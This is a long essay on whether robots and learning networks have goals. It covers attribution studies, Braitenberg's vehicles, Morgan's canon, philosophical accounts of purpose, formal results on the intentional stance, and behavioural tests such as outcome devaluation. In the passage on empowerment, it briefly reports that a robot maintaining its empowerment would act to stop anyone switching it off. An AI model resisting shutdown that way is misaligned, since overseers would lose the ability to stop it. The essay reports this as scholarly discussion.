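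According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many researchers were still using the original film 75 years later. But one film can't separate the effects of different cues. In 2000, Tremoulet and Feldman showed people a single small shape that changed speed and direction once. The larger the change, the more alive the shape seemed. In a later experiment on chasing by Gao and colleagues, arrow-like shapes moved at random but always pointed at a disc that the participant was steering. Participants felt that the shapes were hunting them as a pack, and this affected their steering, although none of the shapes was following the disc.

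These cues probably make a robot look more purposeful after it has learned. Before learning, the collision robot turned when it hit something, so onlookers could see the cause. Afterwards, it turned in open space in response to an infrared signal they could not see. Robots that react to one another provide even stronger cues. In the mid-twentieth century, the neuroscientist Grey Walter built light-seeking robots. When two such robots carry lamps, each one's movements change what the other senses. Pfeifer and Bongard recount that Walter compared the resulting behavior to mating dances and territorial aggression.

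People don't always choose the mental description. In 2019, Marchesi and colleagues showed over 100 people short picture stories about a humanoid robot and asked them to place a slider between a fully mechanical explanation (0) and a fully mental one (100). The average was about 41. The slider gave participants a mechanical explanation, whereas Heider and Simmel's students would have had to think of one themselves. Heberlein and Adolphs reported in 2004 that a woman with damage to both amygdalae, brain structures involved in emotion, described Heider and Simmel's film in mainly geometrical terms, though she could see the movements normally. So how people describe a display depends partly on the viewer.

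### Why it is easier to build than to infer

Braitenberg's carts can look afraid or aggressive, although each has only two sensors and two wires. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, an introduction to a computer simulation of the carts, explains the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" that he drew from them: guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that produces the behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his further point that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

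Observers can misread simple machines for two reasons. First, behaviour depends on the controller, the body and the environment together, but an observer can easily credit the controller with all of it. Pfeifer and Bongard repeat an example from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, in which an ant takes a winding path across a beach. Much of the path's complexity comes from the pebbles and puddles, and the ant may only be turning away from whatever is on one side. Second, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so an analyst has to rule out alternatives that a builder, who needs only one working mechanism, can ignore.

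Even recordings from inside the machine may not be enough. Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, connected a LEGO robot to a culture of cortical neurons. Signals from the robot's left and right ultrasonic sensors stimulated different sites in the culture. An algorithm used the order in which eight neurons first fired to determine which side the nearest object was on, and steered the robot accordingly. The robot avoided obstacles for 1,500 seconds without any learning.

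Marom and colleagues then imagined a scientist who didn't know about the steering algorithm and suspected that the network represented left and right by its overall firing rate. To test that idea, the researchers counted all the spikes in 5-millisecond steps over a tenth of a second, ignoring which neuron had fired. A statistical classifier used these counts to identify which sensor had triggered the stimulation, with an accuracy of about 0.9 on data it had not seen, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The scientist would have had good evidence for the wrong mechanism, because the algorithm never used the counts.

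The classifier showed that the counts carried information about the obstacle, but it couldn't show that the robot used this information. An experimenter could test this by changing the counts while keeping the order of the first spikes the same. The steering should not change. Marom and colleagues accept that experiments might identify the right mechanism in their robot, where they know there is one, but they doubt that biological systems always have a single design principle to find.

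Braitenberg's law applies less well to networks that learn. He chose every wire in his simplest carts, so he understood how they worked once he had invented them. Porr and Wörgötter chose a learning rule, but needed a long mathematical argument to work out what the trained pathway computed. Building such a network is still easier than inferring its design from its behaviour, but the builder may not understand the result.

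### The names of program parts

Builders can mislead themselves with the names they choose. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about this in a newsletter for AI researchers in 1976, calling such names "wishful mnemonics". Dr. Dobb's describes their use as one of three main mistakes he identified in the field. His examples were programs or data structures called "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented part of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later included the lure of such names in a list of fallacies about AI.

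His test works well on the networks in earlier sections. If we rename the endotaxis network's "goal cell" G0034, switching to another such cell still redirects the animal, so the old name was justified. Porr and Wörgötter's "desired state" is less justified, because under a neutral name nothing in the circuit suggests desire. The word "sentience" in the DishBrain paper's title caused a similar dispute, although the paper defined it.

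Renaming a structure in a program removes only the evidence for a goal that came from its name. An ambitious name can suggest a goal that isn't there, but a plain name can also hide a goal representation, as when a programmer uses "BUFFER" for a structure that holds a target and steers every action towards it.

### Morgan's canon and its critics

Students of animal behaviour faced this problem long before roboticists did. In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental capacity if a lower one is enough. His best-known example was his dog Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to put his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. He needed about three weeks of repetition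 before he went straight to the right place. A passer-by who had not seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

Morgan's canon favours explaining the heap-forming robots by "turns away from what is at its side" over "wants a tidy floor", and the robots' program confirms the first explanation. The canon is harder to justify as a general guide to the truth. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that a lower explanation isn't more likely to be true just because it is lower. Morgan himself didn't think a simple explanation had to be correct, and he later added that the canon allows a higher explanation when there is independent evidence for the capacity. In 2008, Simon Fitzpatrick argued that we should drop the canon and follow the evidence, and that when the evidence doesn't favour either explanation, we should suspend judgement rather than assume the lower one.

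Observers can't always tell which explanation is lower. Pfeifer and Bongard note that moving a hand in a straight line takes much more neural control than swinging it around the body, although the straight movement looks simpler. An observer who ranked mechanisms by how simple the behaviour looked would put these two in the wrong order.

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite error to anthropomorphism "anthropodenial", the refusal to see humanlike characteristics in animals that may have them. His argument is strongest for apes, because their common ancestry with humans makes it plausible that similar processes cause similar behavior in similar circumstances. A wheeled robot shares no ancestry with us, so its resemblance to a frightened animal is much weaker evidence of fear. This is a good reason to be stricter with robots than with apes, and it doesn't depend on Morgan's canon.

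### What refusing mental terms can cost

In 1946, Hebb, after whom the learning rule is named, gave an example of how avoiding mental terms can make behaviour harder to understand. For two years, staff at the Yerkes laboratories tried to describe the temperament of their chimpanzees without anthropomorphic terms. According to Hebb, they ended up with an almost endless list of separate acts in which nobody could find any order. When they used words for emotions and attitudes, which summarised the pattern in those acts, they could quickly describe how one animal differed from another, and a newcomer could use the description to handle the animals safely.

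Heider and Simmel also used words like "chases" and "fight" in their own account of the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The course notes *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* describe attributing a goal to a furnace as a little presumptuous, but often very useful for communication. Despite his warnings, Braitenberg didn't want to remove goals from science. In a manifesto reprinted in *Structural aspects of biological cybernetics* (van Hemmen, Schüz and Aertsen, 2014), he wrote that brain science and engineering, unlike physics, both deal with functions directed to a goal.

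A goal description can also predict behaviour that a list of past movements would not. Someone who knows that the animal in the endotaxis model is heading for the water can predict that it will take a newly learned shortcut. The same description gives a researcher reason to look for whatever selects water over cheese. Dennett's intentional stance is based on this kind of prediction. Describing the Swiss robots as "tidying up" works less well. It correctly predicts that cubes will end up together, but wrongly predicts that a robot will collect more of them once it can detect those straight ahead.

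According to Shalizi's summary, Braitenberg's book makes its machines gradually more complicated until it becomes irresistible to describe them as having intentions. Observers can reach that point well before there is good evidence for such a description. Goal descriptions are still useful as hypotheses, provided that someone is prepared to test them where their predictions differ from those of a simpler account.

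### One sentence at three levels

The statement that Kühn and Stamatescu's board agent "identifies the goal and avoids obstacles" could be a report of behaviour, an account of the mechanism or a claim about intention.

| Level | Rewritten sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Over repeated runs, the agent reaches the top row in fewer steps and hits fewer obstacles. | Counts of steps and collisions over many runs, compared with an agent that doesn't learn |
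| Mechanism | Penalties weaken the links from "occupied" inputs to moves in that direction, and the final score adjusts the links used along the path. | The learning rule, the weights before and after, and a check that undoing the weight changes brings back the collisions |
| Attributed intention | The agent represents the top row as the place to reach and chooses moves because they lead there. | An internal state that stands for the top row, and a change in the agent's route when someone alters only that state |

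The first sentence would be true of any agent that produced the same counts, whatever its mechanism. Supporting the second requires an intervention because, as with the spike counts in Marom's robot, a weight can vary with behaviour without causing it. Evidence for the third would show only that the agent represents a goal. An intention in the full sense would also require a reason for going to the top row. Kühn and Stamatescu's results support the first two sentences, but they describe no internal state that would support the third.

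## What would make it true that a network has a goal

The board agent appears to have no internal state for the top row. This counts against its having a goal only if a goal has to be an internal state, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Some tie goals to feedback, some to how well a goal description predicts behaviour, and others to a history of selection or to how organisms maintain themselves. We can test each account on the collision robot, because we know its wiring. After learning, it turns away when a range finder responds, and its touch switches stay open.

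### Signals from the goal

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argues that some machines are purposeful in their own right. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock isn't purposeful in this sense, although people design clocks for a purpose, because its movement has no particular final condition. The paper does count a target-seeking torpedo, which keeps correcting its course using signals from the target. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the correction. If each correction overshoots, the swings grow and the machine misses. The paper describes the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their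 mouth.

The collision robot qualifies under this account, though awkwardly. A range-finder reading makes the robot turn, and turning lowers the reading, which weakens the turn. But the signals come from the wall, which the robot moves away from, and "touching nothing" is hardly a final condition that it reaches. The account fits Porr's simulated light-seeking robot better.

Feedback accounts have trouble with goals that don't exist, because a nonexistent goal can't send signals. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give the example of a musician who trains for years to perform at a concert hall that no longer stands. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this kind of objection in 1959, and *Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of purpose, counts him among the critics who made feedback accounts hard to defend. A defender could reply that the error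 signal only has to compare the present state with a stored value, whether or not anything in the world matches it, but this makes the goal depend on the stored value, so the account becomes one about internal states.

Feedback accounts also count too many systems as goal-directed. Nagel needed an extra condition to exclude the marble in a bowl. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several versions of that condition and finds a counterexample to each. If a goal-directed system must depend on two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and temperature both affect it. If it must have two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring these forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum and magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90 percent water, because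 each responds only to the blood. Bedau concludes that the approach fails because we can't explain what a goal is without mentioning what is good.

### Goals as patterns that help us predict

On Dennett's account, a system has goals if we predict its behaviour better by treating it as a rational agent than by working from its physics. Whether it has goals isn't a matter of taste, because he argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the details, even if no one has found that description.

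Recording the robot's steering ten times a second for an hour gives 36,000 numbers. "It avoids touching things" and "it turns away from whatever its range finders detect" both summarise much of this list in a few words, but the second is more accurate. If we hang a curtain in the arena that is too soft to close a switch, the robot has no reason to turn under the goal description, but it will turn because its range finders detect the curtain. We could keep the goal description by adding that the robot believes curtains are hard, but the range-finder description explains the turn without that extra assumption.

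The usual objection to this account is that it gives goals to thermostats. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) report in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that some AI researchers do classify thermostats as agents, while philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas hold that they only behave as if they were. Dennett accepted that the account applies to thermostats. In *True Believers* (1981), he pointed out that nothing ties a bare thermostat's two states to warmth, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. As we add sensors and different ways of heating, fewer interpretations fit, but the device doesn't suddenly acquire real beliefs at any point. By contrast, saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know.

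His reply is convincing if having a goal is a matter of degree. It won't satisfy someone who thinks two machines could behave identically while only one has a goal, because on his account behaviour determines whether a machine has a goal.

### A history of selection

Another group of philosophers defines a trait's function by its history. On the standard version, the function is the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait, so the function of the heart is to pump blood. This explains how a trait can malfunction. *Teleology* compares a severely diseased heart with a wooden spoon, since neither can pump but only the heart is defective. Some philosophers extend the account to other kinds of selection, which could include learning.

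The collision robot's range-finder weights have their present values partly because of what they do. They mostly stopped changing once they made the robot turn in time, and would have kept changing if the turns had not prevented collisions. So it is reasonable to say that the learned pathway has the function of keeping the collision switches open, and that it malfunctions if a wire comes loose. But this function is not enough to give the whole robot a goal, since a heart also has a function and doesn't want anything.

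Oddly, this account implies that if a manufacturing fault gave another robot exactly the same forty weights, that robot would drive identically, yet its turns would have no learned function. Defenders can reply that some facts depend on the past. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, even if shops accept it. This is a good answer for functions, which concern what a part is supposed to do, but it seems less convincing for goals, which are meant to explain what a system does now.

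### Keeping oneself going

Barandiaran and Rama look instead at how a system is organised in the present. An organism has to keep working to exist, and the heart ought to pump because the rest of the body depends on it. They extend this to behaviour, where repeating a habit strengthens the circuits that produce it. A single habit, they write, "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject", and an agent has something to maintain only when it has a web of habits that depend on one another.

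They reject the idea that a goal is simply an end state. If it were, an agent could never fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and the ultimate goal of every animal would be to die. Instead, they set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

- **Initiation.** The goal has to shape the action from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note on a walk did not go out to find it, but does bend down to pick it up.
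- **Compensating execution.** The agent corrects for disturbances, or switches to another method if something blocks its way.
- **Meaningful termination.** Success leads on to something else that the agent is doing. Failure leads to another attempt, an adjustment, a different method, or giving up in a way that fits its other goals. A washing machine stuck in one cycle does none of these.

The robot partly meets the second requirement, because it turns for as long as the obstacle is in range and can fall back on its reflex. It is doubtful that it meets the requirement for initiation, since a range-finder reading starts the turn whether or not a collision would have followed. As for termination, the robot adjusted after failures while it was learning, but after a successful turn it resumes its constant forward speed, and the turn serves no further aim. In the runs where it parked in front of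 an obstacle, it stayed there.

Barandiaran and Rama would also object that the robot has nothing at stake, because its weights last with the power off and it doesn't have to avoid walls to go on existing. The DEP robots are slightly closer to Barandiaran and Rama's idea of a habit, because the robots' weights fade unless movement renews them.

The difficulty for this account is that people pursue goals that endanger them. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that an agent maintains its identity as well as its body, so a musician may risk her health to remain a musician. This answer helps, but it makes self-maintenance so broad that it is hard to say which goals the concept would exclude.

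### A state that stands for the outcome

Whether a network has a goal is clearest on accounts that require it to represent the goal. The collision robot has no goal on these accounts, because no part of its circuit represents open switches or a clear path. They also allow for goals that can't be reached. If someone gave the heading controller the coordinates of a place outside its building, it would keep steering towards that place without ever reaching it.

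Representational accounts of goals don't fully explain what makes a state stand for anything. A pair of stored numbers represents a place only because of how the rest of the controller uses them or how they got there, so these accounts have to rely on one of the others. Barandiaran and Rama also deny that a goal has to be explicitly encoded, since it may exist only in how the whole system responds to obstacles and failures.

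The accounts disagree more about other cases, such as the accidental duplicate or a mouse that goes back to where a water dish used to be.

| Account | Collision robot | Accidental duplicate | Thermostat | Mouse and missing dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Yes, loosely | Yes, loosely | Yes | Doubtful, since no signal comes from the water |
| Intentional stance | Barely | Barely | Barely | Yes |
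| History of selection | A function, at least | No learned function | Only through its designer | Yes |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Goal representation | No | No | A minimal one, if the dial counts | Yes, if it has something like endotaxis's goal cell |

### Every behaviour is the best way to do something

A further problem with treating a system as a rational agent is that we may be able to make any behaviour look rational if we can choose the system's beliefs as well as its goals. McGregor and colleagues formalised this suspicion as a theorem.

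They assume a system that has a finite set of inputs and outputs, acts in separate steps, and may behave randomly. An observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs but knows nothing about its internal workings. The observer then imagines an environment that includes a success signal. If no other behaviour would give a higher chance of at least one success in that environment, the observer may describe the system as pursuing that success. The imagined environment can be very different from the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

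On this definition, every system has a goal, because we can imagine a world where every behaviour succeeds and is therefore optimal. We could try to exclude such cases by requiring a goal for which the system's actual behaviour is the only optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every deterministic system still meets this requirement and only random ones fail. A random system is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, so are the behaviours it mixes, which means the random behaviour is never the only optimal one.

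A simplified robot shows why. It receives one of two inputs, "near" or "clear", and either turns or drives straight. We can define a world that sends the inputs at random and gives the robot a one-in-two chance of success at each step, but only while it has always turned after "near" and driven straight after "clear". If it keeps to this pattern for ever, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it first breaks the pattern at the third step, it has had only two chances, and its probability of success is 1 − ½ × ½, or 75 percent. The pattern is therefore the only optimal behaviour in that world. But we can define another world in the same way to make the only optimal behaviour turning in open space and driving straight at walls, or spinning on the spot.

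Requiring the beliefs to change sensibly doesn't help much either. McGregor and colleagues prove that behaviour which is optimal for one imagined world remains optimal, after each new input, for an updated version of it. The update follows Bayes' rule for revising probabilities, except that it also assumes success hasn't happened yet. Suppose an agent either succeeds at once and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y, and can't tell the rooms apart. Even if it ends up in X nine times out of ten, it should act as if it were in Y, because it still has something to gain only in Y.

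The guarantee can fail when we compare a system only with others that have equally limited memory. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver can't remember which junctions he has passed. His best available strategy is random, and no set of beliefs that updates in this way fits it.

### Beliefs read off from internal states

Even after looking inside a system, an observer still has to choose how to interpret it. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that a good regulator, something that keeps a system in a desired condition, has to be a model of that system. Braitenberg's carts seem to be counterexamples, since they work with only two wires. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version, in which an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

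Suppose a toy robot without a reflex has two internal states, "straight" and "turning". A wall is far, near or touching. Driving straight changes far to near and near to touching. Turning changes near to far and leaves far as it is. Once the robot touches the wall, it is stuck. The robot goes into "turning" when its sensor reads near or touching, and into "straight" when the sensor reads far. If it starts by driving straight with the wall far away, it alternates forever between two combinations, straight with far and turning with near.

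The observer first decides which combinations count as good, for example all those without touching. The robot is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that it never leaves, and these two form such a set. The observer then says that when the robot is driving straight, it "believes" the wall is far, and when it is turning, it "believes" the wall is near. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way always update consistently with what the robot senses and always imply that its goal is met.

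But the observer could have included turning with far, since that combination also leads back to the other two. A turning robot would then "believe" only that it isn't touching the wall. The observer could even choose touching as the goal. The toy robot is good at that too if it starts against a wall, because it stays there.

Virgo and colleagues accept this. They say that the goal and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. They also apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. They call such an interpretation trivial. A detective who rules out suspects as she learns more is at the other extreme. The toy robot lies in between, because its supposed belief changes with what it senses.

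Bedau objects to making goals depend on human interests, since organisms that nobody discovers would then have no goals. Virgo and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real whether or not anyone interprets them. This allows undiscovered organisms to have goals, but it doesn't pick out a single goal for the toy robot, because the robot's patterns fit both the goal of avoiding the wall and the goal of staying against it.

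### Networks that minimise "risk"

*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) raises the same issue for Hebbian networks. It studies two-layer networks whose outputs act on the environment. Active inference is the theory that agents both perceive and act to reduce variational free energy, which roughly measures how badly their model of the world fits what they sense.

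They make three assumptions. Activity and learning both reduce the same cost function. Each unit responds to its weighted inputs along an S-shaped curve. And a modulating signal Γ, between 0 and 1, arrives after a delay and scales the learning of the output connections:

weight change ∝ (1 − 2Γ) × average of (output × input) + a stabilising term

When Γ is 0, this is ordinary Hebbian learning. At 0.5 the Hebbian part vanishes, and at 1 it reverses. Isomura and colleagues prove that the cost function of such a network matches the free energy of an agent making decisions in a partly hidden world. The match is term by term, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible over time. Activity in the middle layer corresponds to beliefs about the world, firing thresholds to prior expectations, and Γ to the risk the agent acts to reduce.

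The older complete class theorem already implied that any network that minimises a cost has some description of this kind, and Isomura and colleagues specify which one. But Γ can be any signal that modulates learning in this way, and it will still appear in the equations as "risk". In their maze simulation, the network had to reach the right-hand edge. They set Γ to 0 if it had moved far enough to the right, 0.45 if it had moved a little to the right, and 0.55 otherwise, which multiplies the Hebbian term by 1, 0.1 and −0.1 respectively. If they had scored movement to the left instead, the same proof would have described the network as reducing the risk of not going left.

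The description is still useful because we can use it to make predictions. Isomura and colleagues estimated the prior expectations from the activity of simulated networks, rebuilt the networks from these estimates, and predicted how well the originals would learn in new mazes. Changing the thresholds also had sensible effects on behaviour. A network that started with a stronger bias to the right did better at first, but later kept favouring the right even when approaching a wall. These simulated networks met the assumptions by design, so the test doesn't show that real neurons meet them.

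### Choosing between descriptions

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which of the permitted descriptions is better, and suspect that the answer involves limited resources. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is similarly permissive. It checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with a rational agent's beliefs and goals, whereas Dennett asks whether the description improves prediction.

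Dennett's requirement eliminates the worst cases. Stating the goal of turning after "near" and driving straight after "clear" requires writing out the robot's entire behaviour, so the goal description is no shorter than the behaviour and predicts nothing new. A better description would be shorter and would also predict what the system does in situations that nobody used to choose the description. Numerical measures of goal-directedness are attempts to make this comparison exact. The description "keeps its switches open" would pass if the robot found another way to avoid contact when its steering jammed, but nothing in its circuit would make it do so.

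A description that perfectly predicts a system's behaviour may still leave something out. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number is 49, although both are true of exactly the same jars. Their framework can't distinguish these beliefs. An account that requires representations can, because it also depends on the form in which a system stores information. This is a reason to look at the mechanism even when we can already predict the behaviour.

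### Whose goal it is

Even if the robot has a goal of some kind, the goal might belong to Porr and Wörgötter, who chose the reflex. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, report an argument by Froese and Ziemke that values supplied from outside can't give a robot purposes of its own. Features of the world have to matter from the system's own perspective. They matter to a living thing because it is always at risk of ceasing to exist, whereas most robots remain intact even if they do nothing. Barandiaran and Rama add that when a machine fails to do what its designers wanted, there are typically no consequences for the machine.

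The best argument on the other side uses a case where the designer makes a mistake. Suppose Porr had meant to build a robot that avoids walls but had reversed the connections of the reflex. The robot would have learned to turn the wrong way, because its behavior depends on the circuit, and his intention explains only why he built it. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant something like this when they called the torpedo's purpose intrinsic, unlike that of a gun, which can just as well be fired at random.

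A goal that someone else installed in a system, even on purpose, may still be the system's own. Animals didn't choose their reflexes, and evolution gave us pain and thirst, but we don't conclude that a thirsty person's goal belongs to evolution. A designer has intentions and evolution doesn't, but that difference doesn't settle whose goal it is. Breeders intended to produce dogs that herd, and the urge to herd is still the dog's.

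The parallel doesn't address the point about having something to lose. Guckelsberger and Salge propose to address it by having robots maintain their empowerment, a value that doesn't specify any particular outcome. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it senses next. It is 2 bits if four actions lead to four distinguishable readings, and zero if every action leads to the same reading. A robot that maintained its empowerment would act to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't affect anything when it is off. The designer still decides that the robot should maintain its empowerment, but no longer decides what it should approach or avoid. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that this doesn't by itself make the robot's existence precarious.

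The case for saying that the collision robot has a goal is weak compared with the case for a sheepdog, though not because the robot was designed. A sheepdog may herd children at a picnic when nobody wants it to, stop when it is tired, or leave them for food. Its urge to herd competes with other things that matter to it. The collision robot has only a reflex, a constant forward speed and the turns it has learned, and it would lose nothing by hitting the wall.

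## Tests that tell a goal from a reflex or a habit

Experimenters can test whether a system's behaviour is more like the sheepdog's herding or the collision robot's turning. They change something that should matter only if the system has a goal, then check whether its behaviour changes. Psychologists working with rats developed the best-known test of this kind.

### Making the food unpleasant

A hungry rat in a box learns to press a lever that delivers food. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, traces one explanation to Edward Thorndike's "Law of Effect" of 1898. On this view, the food strengthens a link between the box and pressing, but the rat learns nothing about the food, so pressing is a habit. Alternatively, the rat presses because it expects food and wants it. Both explanations predict that a hungry rat will press.

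The goal and habit explanations lead to different predictions about what a rat will do once it no longer wants the food. Outcome devaluation tests this by making an outcome less valuable and checking whether the action that produced it declines before any new learning. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a final test where the lever delivered nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. This happened in two experiments, one with the two foods on separate days and one that alternated them within each session.

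If the lever had still delivered the food during the test, each unpleasant mouthful could have weakened the habit directly, so a rat acting only from habit could have passed. Blaisdell sees this problem in an earlier experiment from Edward Tolman's laboratory, in which rats ran a maze for bran mash nine times and then found sunflower seeds, which they liked less. They ran more slowly on the next trial, but by then they had already encountered the seeds in the maze. Adams and Dickinson's control group also rules out the possibility that a food aversion of any kind makes rats less active. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

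In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla made the test more specific by training each rat to perform two actions for two foods. Suppose pressing a lever earns sugar solution, pulling a chain earns pellets, and each food is worth 1. A habit learner stores a strength of 1 for each action. If the pellets then become worthless, both strengths stay at 1 until the learner tries the actions again. A learner that stores which action leads to which food now values pressing at 1 and pulling at 0. Like the second learner, the rats cut back on the action that had earned the devalued food but not on the other.

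An engineer could still build something that passes this test without a goal, by wiring it to stop pulling the chain whenever a sensor detects that it is sick of pellets. Experimenters can rule this out by swapping which action earns which reward for some animals, since no fixed wire would then work for all of them.

Failing the devaluation test doesn't show that an animal has no goals. In 1982, Adams found that rats pressed less for a devalued food if they had earned 100 rewards during training, but not if they had earned 500. The same action can therefore become a habit with practice. Rats also often need to taste the devalued food again before they stop working for it, apparently because they have to learn that they no longer like it.

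To apply the test to the collision robot, someone could disconnect its touch switches after training. The robot would still turn away from obstacles, because the learned pathway runs straight from the range finders to the motors. The board agent would also keep to its old path if the modellers changed the scoring but gave it no new scores.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

An action directed at an outcome should also decline when it no longer affects whether that outcome occurs. In a 1986 experiment, Colwill and Rescorla again trained rats to perform two actions, each of which earned a different food, then began to give them one of the foods for free as well. The rats did less of the action that earned that food and kept doing the other.

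In an omission test, the experimenter cancels the reward whenever the animal performs the action. Holland (1979) played rats a tone that signalled food but withheld the food if they approached the food tray during the tone. The rats learned to approach the tray anyway. An onlooker would have said that they were trying to get the food, although approaching the tray prevented its delivery.

Simple learners can pass these tests more easily than devaluation, because they experience the new arrangement during the test and can learn from it. Under omission, a network with a three-factor rule would gradually stop pressing because pausing brings more food, even if it didn't represent the food. Similarly, for the cultured neurons that Masumori's group trained, the runs in which the pulses stopped at random suggest that the link between the neurons' response and the end of the pulses mattered for learning,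 but they don't suggest that a trained culture represents that link.

Suppose someone closed the collision robot's switch on the obstacle's side after every range-finder signal, whether or not the robot had turned. The signals would still arrive in the order that strengthens the range-finder connections, so the robot would probably turn more and more sharply. We would not expect this from an agent that turned only because turning kept the switch from closing.

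### Blocking the route and moving the target

In 1908, Carr and Watson trained rats to run a maze, then shortened one of its alleys. The rats ran into the end wall. Blaisdell compares them to sleepwalkers who bump into furniture that someone has moved. A habit carries on after such a change, while an animal heading for a goal should look for another way to reach it.

A robot that turns at random after each collision will eventually find its way out of most rooms, so getting past the obstacle isn't enough to pass this test. If the animal takes the best remaining route on its first attempt, that would be better evidence. A system with a goal representation can still fail if its map is out of date. The endotaxis network, for example, was slow to unlearn a closed shortcut, although its goal cell still represented the right place.

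If the experimenter moves a lamp, a cart with crossed wires will follow it to its new position because the light reaches the cart's sensors. A test that moves the target must therefore use one that gives off no signal, and the animal must learn the new location without practising the route to it.

One version of this test introduces the target late. Blaisdell describes Tolman and Honzik's 1930 experiment with a maze of 15 linked T-shaped sections. One group of rats found food at the end on every trip, while another found none until the 11th. On the 12th trip, the second group's errors dropped sharply, and these rats performed at least as well as the first group. A learner that relies only on reward should have improved gradually from the 11th trip on. A network like endotaxis, which can learn its map before it finds a reward, would improve suddenly, as the rats did.

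### Habits that look like planning

Researchers also use the two-step task, which is popular in human studies, because it produces many choices to analyse. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, examined how well it separates planning from habit, partly with a simplified version. In that version, the player chooses A or B. A leads to state a on 80 percent of trials and to state b on the other 20 percent, and B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swap from time to time.

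Suppose a player chooses A, lands in b by the rare route, and gets a reward. A habit learner that repeats rewarded choices will choose A again. A planner will switch to B, because B leads to b more often. Researchers therefore look for players who repeat a choice when the reward came by the common route but switch when it came by the rare route.

Akam and colleagues found that a simulated habit learner showed a similar pattern in the simplified task, even though its learning rule ignored the route. After a correct choice, the probability of a reward by the common route was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and by the rare route 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. After a wrong choice, both probabilities were 16 percent. Rewards by the common route therefore came mostly after correct choices, which the learner already tended to prefer and so was more likely to repeat. Adding a term for repeating correct choices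 to the statistical analysis removed the false sign of planning.

Other strategies still looked like planning after this correction. One of them follows four fixed rules:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in a | A |
| No reward in a | B |
| Reward in b | B |
| No reward in b | A |

A player can follow these rules without considering where A or B leads. If a is the better state, the rules select A after 80 percent of visits to either state, so the player chooses correctly on 80 percent of trials. A correct choice is rewarded 68 percent of the time and a wrong one 32 percent, so the player earns a reward on 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 61 percent of trials, minus a little for the trials just after a swap. In the simulations, the planner earned a reward on 64.9 percent of trials and the ordinary habit learner on 59.4 percent. An animal could therefore gain by learning the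 four rules. Researchers can detect this strategy by testing whether earlier trials also affect the next choice, because under these rules only the last trial does.

Another strategy is to keep a running estimate of which state is better and always choose A when the estimate favours state a. This earned about as much as planning, and Akam and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two with regression analyses, only by fitting complete models of each strategy to the choices. A player using this strategy does represent something about the world, because it tracks which state is currently better. But it doesn't work out what A will lead to, so "habit" is a fair name for the last stage of its decision.

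Despite these results, Akam and colleagues consider the evidence for planning strong in people who have been told how the task works. They worry more about studies of animals, which usually need long training. A later version of the task, described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, also reverses which choice usually leads to which state, so fixed rules such as "reward in a, so choose A" stop working after a reversal.

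### A goal signal in the fruit fly

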